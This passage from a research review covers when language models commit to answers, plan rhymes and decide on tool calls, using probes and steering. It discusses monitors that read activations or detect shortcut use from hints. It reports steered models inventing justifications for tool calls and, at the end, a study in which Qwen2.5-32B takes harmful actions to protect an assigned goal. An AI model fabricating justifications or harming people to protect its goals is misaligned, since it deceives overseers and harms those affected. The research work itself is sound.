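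Zhang and colleagues, whose Qwen model favoured its eventual verdict before the verdict was readable, define commitment by how long a preference lasts instead of by the size of a jump. With δ as the log-odds of an immediate "yes" over an immediate "no", they define three quantities:

- *Answer onset* is the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the text.
- *Commitment time* is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which the favoured verdict does not change again before onset.
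- *Lead* is the number of tokens between the two.

Suppose the final verdict is "yes" and a program can first read it at token 43. If δ reaches 3 at token 10, falls below zero at token 20, then rises to 2.5 at token 30 and stays positive, the commitment time is token 30 and the lead is 13 tokens.

A trace can fail to meet this definition, though every trace meets the largest-jump definition. In a task comparing two sums, two of the 64 traces had no commitment time. The measure also uses log-odds, which avoids the distortion near 0% and 100%.

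It is less suited to monitoring because it requires knowledge of the later text. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. The rule picked the eventual verdict 95% of the time in the comparison task, but only 51% to 52% of the time, close to chance, in three versions of a task about whether a sum was even. In the even-or-odd traces, the favoured verdict changed between 2.4 and 6.6 times on average, so a strong preference at one moment was often temporary.

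In a second experiment, the researchers tuned rules on some of the traces. These rules did much better, predicting 89% to 100% of the verdicts in small test sets of 19 to 29 traces. But each rule also required the model to have completed a set share of the response, between 35% and 75%. This would be hard to apply to open-ended reasoning, because its length isn't known in advance.

The size of the lead depends on the response format. In the main task, the model writes two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict, each on its own line. The fourth line already reveals the answer, but the program doesn't count it as stated until the fifth. The average lead was 17 tokens and the median was 10. In a replication with stricter formatting, the averages fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. A lead of 3.5 tokens is roughly the distance from the word "even" to the verdict, so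 in that case the model may have settled on its answer only when it wrote "even" or "odd".

There is little causal evidence so far. The strongest steering that Zhang and colleagues report shifted δ by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.58. It flipped the favoured verdict in 1.6% of the states tested and changed none of the written verdicts.

### Reasoning after the answer is decodable

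In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "performative" reasoning, in which a model's activations reveal its answer well before its text does. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond and on general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, with a forced answer, and with a second language model that read the text and could decline to guess.

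The performativity score compares how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A score near zero means the two rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the knowledge questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the text reader matched it only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% throughout. Many of these traces would probably fail the selection rule in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, because the model could have answered correctly without reasoning.

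Some of the gap may come from how Boppana and colleagues set up the comparison. They trained the probe to predict the eventual answer, but asked the text reader whether the model had already committed to one. A reader that had to name the most likely answer might have scored higher early in the trace, though it might have solved the question itself instead of following the reasoning.

On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose gradually for all three methods. Each trace could still have a sharp boundary, because averaging over many questions smooths out jumps that occur at different points.

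Words such as "wait" do not show when a model settles on an answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were less than half as common in the highly confident traces (0.020 versus 0.045 per step), but they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. Scalena and colleagues likewise found hedging words about as often after the boundary as before it. Such language may instead indicate that a question is difficult for the model.

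The accuracy of a monitor that reads activations also depends on which activations it uses. According to *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own summary of the work by Boppana and colleagues, probes that combined activations from all the tokens so far averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU. Probes that used a single token reached at most 32%, where guessing gives 25%. In the short responses studied by Zhang and colleagues, a linear readout from the current token had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with δ. The correlation fell to 0.44 when they trained the readout on other prompt formats and applied it to a reworded prompt.

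### Step-by-step mismatches and late layers

Li and colleagues examined nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

They sorted the disagreements into overlapping types and attributed 58.0% of them to "confabulated steps", in which the model keeps writing after it has committed. That figure may include many steps that did not follow an early commitment. A step counts as confabulated if the two checks disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, which can also happen when the text has stated the answer but the lens stays below 0.3. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which commitment did not precede the written answer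 by two or more steps.

A replacement test gives better evidence that some of this text does not influence the answer. When Li and colleagues substituted other text for steps that met only the confabulation criterion, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a difference consistent with chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

Within a single pass through the model, the answer's probability rose mostly in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of layers for 12 of 14 configurations. Because the probability grew at most 125-fold, an even rise in log-odds would put less than half of the increase there, so the log-odds must have risen faster in those layers. But the logit lens can miss an answer that earlier layers represent in another form, so a late rise may show when the model converts an answer into a word instead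 of when it works the answer out.

To test for a causal role, Li and colleagues took d, the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the answer token, and changed the activation h at one layer to

h − α(h·d)d.

Setting α to 1 removes the answer's direction completely, and the other values tested (3, 5 and 10) reverse it. The reported results are for the value that changed the answer's probability the most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA, a planning task, at 86% of the model's depth. There the intervention switched the result between right and wrong on 11 of 20 problems (55%). On GPQA-Diamond, it never switched more than 10% of the results.

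This shows that the answer's direction can matter, but reversing the direction of an output word can stop a model from writing that word even if it reached the answer by another route. In some ProsQA examples, the model produced only repeated fragments of the answer, so a change from a right to a wrong answer could reflect damaged text. The effect also did not always peak late. On MATH-500, the same model was most affected halfway through its layers.

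### Early commitment as a sign of shortcuts

If a model takes its answer from a hint or a loophole, it may be ready to give that answer before its reasoning supports it. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether truncating the reasoning can reveal this. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems, each in its normal form and again with the correct answer added as a hint.

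For each of the 100 solutions, the researchers cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut. They recorded the first cut at which at least four of the five matched the model's final answer. The median position of this cut was 73% of the way through the reasoning for normal solutions and 3% for solutions with the hint.

In 43 of the 50 pairs, the model committed to its answer later in the normal solution than in the hinted one. The AUROC was 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. The best cutoff classified 89% of the solutions correctly, but accuracy would probably be lower on new cases because the researchers chose the cutoff on the same data. In the 40 pairs where both solutions were right, the AUROC rose to 0.931, so the method was not just detecting mistakes.

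However, the hint stayed in the prompt when Shen and colleagues forced the early answers, so the model could copy it. The experiment shows that a model can answer early when the answer is in the prompt, but it does not show that the written reasoning was a pretence. An informative control would remove the hint before forcing the answers, much as Macar and colleagues did in their resampling experiment.

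The method can miss shortcuts and can also raise false alarms. On the four hinted problems the model got wrong, it typically settled on an answer as late as in ordinary reasoning, or later. Easy problems can cause false alarms because a model may settle on the answer at once without using a shortcut, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done on many knowledge questions.

False alarms would matter most where shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 1% of solutions use a shortcut and that the method misclassifies 11% of solutions with shortcuts and 11% of those without. Out of 10,000 solutions, it would flag 89 of the 100 that used a shortcut and 1,089 that did not, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing the method's results with a baseline from similar tasks and using the results to rank traces for closer inspection. The method also takes too much computation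 for routine live monitoring, since checking a single solution can require generating dozens of extra answers.

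## Intervention experiments: plans formed ahead of the text

In planning, the model represents a later word before it writes the text leading up to that word, and the representation shapes that text. This differs from the commitment boundary, where an answer becomes fixed after the model has written the reasoning that leads to it. The standard test for planning is the rhyming couplet, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and fit a sentence the model has not yet written.

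### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. An internal representation of a word or concept is a plan only if it causes both of these:

1. Forward planning. The model outputs the word at some point after the next token.
2. Backward planning. The model writes a context that suits the word.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is", which leads to "Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital.

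A probe that predicts a later word from the activations cannot establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. From the activations at "4", a probe could learn to predict the "10" three steps later, but the model only has to add 2 each time. The later token follows from the current one, so the model doesn't need to represent it in advance. To find a plan, researchers have to change the suspected representation and check the effect on both the later word and the words before it.

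### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used intervention experiments to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features, most inactive at any moment and many interpretable.

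Features for the rhyming sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining sound and meaning only when the last word was due.

Three interventions tested whether these features mattered:

- When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit" instead and dropped the comparison "like a".
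- They suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The injected word also changed the rest of the line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. This result meets both conditions for planning.

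The 70% measures how often an inserted plan takes effect, not how often the model plans unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model did not always plan. They also describe their case studies as selected successes, since the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One of their sample lines for the "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

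*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result in a later model, using a second tool, the J-lens. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed that line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". This is one worked example, but it does not depend on transcoder features.

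### Planning or improvising in a small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a semi-automatic test. For each token that a model writes, the method first finds a set of sparse-autoencoder features that accounts for at least 60% of the prediction. It then applies two criteria to them:

- *Future-token encoding*: read through the logit lens, the feature promotes a token that appears later in the output.
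- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature counts as planning if it meets both criteria, and as improvisation if it promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before that token appears.

Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so Gemma appears to have improvised the rhyme there, whereas Haiku planned it in advance.

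They also tested 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. The method could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. Planning made up 54% of the labelled problems but 22% of all 60. The method gives no label when, for example, the later token is already in the prompt or suppression produces nonsense.

The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It often planned too, but towards a wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

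Some of the 13 may be false positives. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that counted as a plan for the "2" in the formula was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. That word probably comes before "tetrahedral", and a transformer's features can't depend on later words, so this one could hardly depend on which formula the program would need. It may just promote "2" in general. Suppressing it could still meet the second criterion by making the model write a different but coherent program in which the "2" never appears. Suppressing unrelated features of similar strength would show how often this happens by chance.

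### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In a related counting task, smaller models computed the number but did not use it to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

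The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. Boosting random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features work partly through other features that select the article.

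Planning over a whole line was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, then let the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered wording did not lead to that rhyme any more than the original wording did. The features suggest that this is because the larger models wrote most of the line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line only near the end.

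Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *What's the Plan?*, that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took the difference between the average activations on two sets of first lines, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

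To test backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The model then had to supply the missing word with nothing in the text to indicate a rhyme. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

The disagreement is partly about standards. Maar and colleagues ask whether the wording favours the rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen ask whether steering makes the wording favour a new rhyme more than the old wording did. The effect of steering the last word is also weak evidence of a plan, because steering makes the activations at "brick" resemble those at "pain". This is close to changing the prompt, and a model that improvised its rhymes would respond the same way.

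Both studies are consistent with planning a few words ahead. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced word choice only near its end. Hanna and Ameisen found features for "night" that were active just before some models wrote "in the night". Small open models seem able to prepare a closing phrase, but there is little evidence that they shape a whole line.

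Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and each task needs its own mechanism. Ordinary training also supplies the correct previous words, so a model's failure to prepare for a later word does not make its later predictions worse. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to create more pressure to plan.

### Planning sites

A probe can sometimes predict a rhyme from a position that has no effect on what the model writes, so Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish two properties of a position. A position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word much better there than at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a prompt with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

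They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal generally grew with model size. For the causal test, they used five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations in every layer, either at that word or at the line break, and sampled 20 second lines per pair. The table gives the share of lines that took the other prompt's rhyme:

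| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which activity at the line break affected the rhyme. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe found a clear signal there, but it had no measurable effect on the rhyme. The other models still relied on the rhyme word itself.

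Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found strong steering at the line break in only two models, Gemma-3-27B and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size.

Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so their test covers forward planning but does not show whether the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. They also used only five prompt pairs. At the most effective single layer, the success rate averaged 63% but ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

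Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the line-break site in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The model then produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could be due to chance, and the test would have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

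This null result rules out a strong effect at the line break but not a plan held elsewhere, since these models may also reread the rhyme word. Jacopin treats it as limiting the Haiku finding for small models, not refuting it.

The same study shows a weakness in position tests. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, steering worked only at the last token. Steering with random directions also had its largest effect there, because that token feeds directly into the next prediction. An effect at only one position can therefore reflect where the output is easiest to change. This objection is weaker for Haiku, where the effective position was several tokens before the rhyme.

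### Does a plan appear abruptly?

None of these studies varied the evidence for a plan in small steps and measured the plan itself, so none applies the steepness test directly. The closest attempt, Jacopin's earlier paper *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), gradually raised the strength of rhyme steering in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and recorded how far the attention heads shifted. The shift grew roughly in proportion to the strength and levelled off at about 15 times the basic strength, with no threshold.

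Factual recall showed a threshold, whereas the response to rhyme steering was proportional. A push from "France" towards "Germany" died out within one or two layers unless it was at least about 1.2 times the distance between the two activations, which resembles the stable regions in perturbation experiments. However, this contrast provides little evidence about plans. Jacopin added a correction in July 2026 stating that the rhyme steering worked at the last token before the rhyme and not at the line break, so the proportional response was to a push on the next word.

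In Gemma-3-27B, the change across depth looks abrupt. Up to about layer 30, replacing the activations at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme. After that, only replacing the activations at the line break worked. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The sharp crossover shows where the copying happens, but it would look the same if the heads copied a weak preference in proportion to its strength.

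The effect also rose abruptly with the number of heads replaced. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three heads at the line break almost never changed the rhyme, while replacing all five changed it 46% of the time. The heads might need to act together, as in a threshold, but the same pattern could arise if each head simply added a fixed amount to the log-odds of the new rhyme. If the log-odds started at −7 and each head added 1.4, the rhyme would change about 6% of the time with three heads replaced and 50% with five. Recording the log-odds for each number of heads would show which explanation is right.

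Hanna and Ameisen found that in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer planning features were active when the model failed to write "an" than when it succeeded. The plan may be present in some sentences and absent in others, or it may vary continuously in strength and succeed when it is strong enough. Comparing failures with successes cannot distinguish these possibilities. Nainani and colleagues searched for the earliest position of each plan, but they used yes-or-no criteria at every position, which cannot reveal a gradual build-up.

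### Competing candidates

Two studies found more than one plan active at once, with the unused plan still available when researchers intervened. In Haiku, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to use "habit" instead. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the tetrahedral-number problem activated one plan for the "2" in the correct formula and another for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. The model followed the wrong plan, but suppressing the minus-sign plan restored the correct formula.

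Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui steered towards one target word or rhyme at a time, so they did not measure competition between possible words or when one candidate excluded another. A model could settle on a rhyming sound at the line break and leave the exact word undecided.

One example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to showing a selection. The model had to choose between A and B, with instructions to consider repeating or switching its last choice. By the end of the prompt, only the strategy that fitted the situation was strongly present in the J-lens. Replacing it with the other strategy reversed the choice, whichever strategy the model had started with. But the paper summarises the J-lens reading across a range of layers at the last token, which does not show when the rejected strategy faded or whether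 the chosen one suppressed it.

In a poem, the words already written may rule out one of two candidate rhymes. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a", "rabbit" fits and "habit" hardly does. If that wording was sampled at random, the two candidates could have been balanced until then, with no internal event selecting one. This differs from the mixed-embedding experiment, in which one of two countries won within a single token position.

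### What an experiment on plan selection would record

Gemma-3-27B would be a suitable model because it is open and has an active site at the line break. The prompts should be first lines after which the model ends the second line with either of two words about equally often. Researchers could then take four measurements:

1. The difference in strength between the two candidates, in every layer and at every token from the line break to the rhyme. This should be a raw score, not a probability.
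2. The share of random restarts from each token that end in each word.
3. The response to a graded swap, in which the activations at the line break move from one candidate to the other in small steps.
4. The strength of the push that the losing candidate needs at each later token in order to win.

The third measurement requires the same written text in every run, so that any growth in the gap between the candidates comes from the network rather than the text. If boosting "rabbit" also weakens "habit" under these conditions, the candidates compete directly.

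The first two measurements would help show whether the model selects a candidate in advance or the words it writes after the line break determine the candidate. If the model has already selected one at the line break, that candidate should lead clearly there in both the restarts and the activations, and the raw differences across many balanced prompts should form two groups. If the later words determine the candidate, both measurements should stay balanced until a particular word, such as "like", and then change together.

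## Probing experiments: decisions to call a tool or take an action

A language model acts on the world by calling tools, which are programs such as a search engine, a calculator or an email client. The model writes a request in a set format, the tool runs, and its result is added to the model's input. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle to work through a task. The choice between calling a tool and answering directly is easier to study than a planned rhyme, because it has only two outcomes and a single token often reveals which one the model chose.

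### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models choose an action before they write any reasoning. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Both benchmarks include some requests that an available tool can fulfil and some that none can. The researchers recorded whether the model eventually called a tool, then trained probes to predict this from the residual stream at several positions, starting just before the first reasoning token.

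At that first position, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark. AUROC dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. The earliest probe and the one at the end agreed more than 80% of the time.

To test for a causal role, they steered with the average difference in early activations between requests with and without a call. The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out requests on which the action flipped:

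| Model and benchmark | Push | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from a call | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from a call | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from a call | 10 | 9 | 11 |
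| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 29 | 52 | 79 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from a call | 9 | 27 | 58 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the strongest pushes in the table flipped between 11% and 79%.

The written reasoning usually supported the flipped decision. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered texts. They agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B made a call on When2Call only because of the steering. In 53 of these, the reasoning justified the call with an invented fact, default value or user wish. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model's reasoning ended in a call to set the volume to 100.

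These results are limited evidence about ordinary reasoning because the researchers applied the steering vector throughout the response, although they took it from the position before the reasoning. The flips show that the direction influences tool calls, but not that the early state had already determined the action. The model also wrote its excuses under steering, so they do not show that its unsteered reasoning is a pretence. Steering only the last token before the reasoning would test both claims better.

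### What else the probe could be reading

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no control for the type or difficulty of the request. They checked specificity only by steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no actions. That check supports the steering result but not the probe result. In both benchmarks, when a request leads to a call, a suitable tool is usually available and the user has supplied the necessary details. A probe could detect these conditions and predict the action even if the model had not yet chosen one.

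A stricter test would use only requests of the same type, some that lead to a tool call and some that don't. Sampling several responses to each request would also help, because a probe applied before the reasoning can at best predict the probability of a call, which may not yet be close to 0% or 100%.

### The tool-call vector

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) controlled the requests much more tightly in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using pairs of prompts that differed by one verb. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, so the first token of a reply is either a marker that opens a tool call or ordinary text. The model called a tool when asked to "write" or "save" a piece of code, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" or "explore" it. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect and set aside 200 of them for testing.

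Copying the layer-24 activation at the last prompt position from the "write" version into the "discuss" version produced a tool call in every test pair. The average difference between the two activations is the tool-call vector. Adding this vector at that position raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "write" prompts from 100% to 0%.

In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the vector also produced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would otherwise have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length produced calls at 0% of those points when added and prevented 1.5% of calls when subtracted.

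The pairs rule out difficulty and subject matter as explanations, since both stay the same, but not the type of request, which changes with the verb. A separate experiment shows that the verb alone does not determine the action. Requests to "review" code led to a call 4% of the time when the tool wrote files and 100% when it submitted reviews. Gong and colleagues report only call rates for this experiment, not activations.

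Their layer-by-layer measurements show why a successful probe is weak evidence of a decision. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request by layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9, but the difference along the tool-call vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23. A layer-1 probe would therefore have predicted the action well from the verb alone, long before the state that controls the call had formed.

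### Competition between graded signals

The text around a request raises the tendency to call a tool. In these prompts it consists of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for the format of a call. Gong and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured the average probability of a call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" for comparison:

| Surrounding text | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
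|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 85% | 0.4% |
| No tool description | 95% | 41% |
| No format template | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template creates the tendency to call a tool, and the tool description makes that tendency depend on the request. The tendency also requires a task, since a greeting or an empty message led to no calls even with all three parts present.

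A request for analysis then suppresses the call. Gong and colleagues broke the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 into features with transcoders, the kind of substitute network used in the rhyme experiments on Claude. Features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two states as features that were more active on "write" requests. When the researchers removed the output of the five strongest suppressing features, the call rate on analysis requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead removed randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%. Suppression also outweighed promotion in the other six models they tested.

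This is competition in the sense that opposing contributions are added into one sum. Each feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The surrounding text raises the logit of the tool-call marker, the suppressing features lower it, and the model writes the marker if its logit is the highest. The action is all-or-none because the model must write one token or another, though the logits can shift by any amount. In the customer-service conversations, subtracting the vector lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, but the model still made most of the calls. Competition as found in ignition would also require each side to weaken the other, which the experiments did not test.

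Nobody in these studies measured a threshold. Gong and colleagues tested the vector at full strength and, in some experiments, at one and a half times that. Their other interventions happen to supply a few points in between. If 0% is the average state for an analysis request and 100% the average for a "write" request, the call rates along the vector were:

| Position along the vector | Intervention | Call rate |
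|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 3% |
| 9% | Five suppressing features removed | 25.5% |
| 26% | Feed-forward outputs swapped, "write" requests | 58% or 93% |
| 75% | Feed-forward outputs swapped, analysis requests | 95% or 99.5% |

Most of the rise comes in the first quarter of the distance, which hints at a steep response. But the paired figures come from activations that match along the vector and differ elsewhere, so position along the vector alone does not determine the action. The rates also pool 200 prompts, and the model could switch actions at a different point for each one.

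The steering results of Esakkiraja and colleagues look additive. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, flips towards a call rose from 16% to 38% to 62%. In log-odds, these are −1.7, −0.5 and 0.5, which are nearly even steps. Individual cases could still jump, because the three points are pooled across cases. As with other steering thresholds, testing this requires steering one prompt in many small steps and recording the marker's lead over the next-best token at each step.

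### Needing a tool and calling one

A model may call a tool it does not need, or fail to call one it does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines need separately for each model, counting a tool as needed if the model fails any of ten attempts at the question without tools. By this definition, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0%.

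A model's activations contain information about whether it needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Chung-En Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to predict, before the reply began, whether the model would fail a task without a tool. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. Yet by default the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

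Cheng and colleagues trained one probe for need and another for action, and found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular at the last prompt token in the final layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Steering along the action direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong choices in two smaller models. There is no similar causal evidence for the need direction.

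They conclude that most errors arise between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it, because the need probe was usually right when the action was wrong. The method partly explains this result, since a probe trained on the true answers about need should match need better than the model's behaviour does. The probe shows that the information is available, but the model may never have used it to form anything like a judgement that it needs a tool.

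The probe may also be detecting how hard the question looks, for instance from the length of a sum. Chung-En Sun and colleagues partly controlled for this. Within a single difficulty level, their probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. They also trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, then compared it with the need probe as a guide for tool calls. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. They acknowledge that this does not rule out surface cues.

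The safest reading is that the activations contain information that would improve the choice, but the model uses it poorly. When Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to follow the need probe, its rate of wrong choices on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

### How far a written choice binds

A choice the model has written stays in its input, whereas an early leaning in the activations can fade. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) measures how strongly such a written choice determines the next action. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by causing harm. The model first chose harm or refusal with a single token, then had to call one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined it. The researchers also inserted each choice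 themselves, so that they could test its effect even when the model would rarely have made it.

After an inserted choice of harm, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, the overall probability of a harmful action is therefore

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w.

A model that chooses harm 20% of the time would act harmfully about 22% of the time.

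In this setting, the choice almost completely determines the action, but the conditions favor that result. The action comes immediately after the choice, the two tools match the two options, and the model receives no new information in between.

The link was much weaker when the text did not state the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. When asked to pick one of two labels, the model gave the harmful one an average probability of 37.5%. In a separate run, when asked to respond to the same scenarios with a tool call, it acted harmfully 73.8% of the time. When it had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, the rate of harmful action was 2.8%. In 84% of the mailbox runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the low rate was not mainly due to caution.

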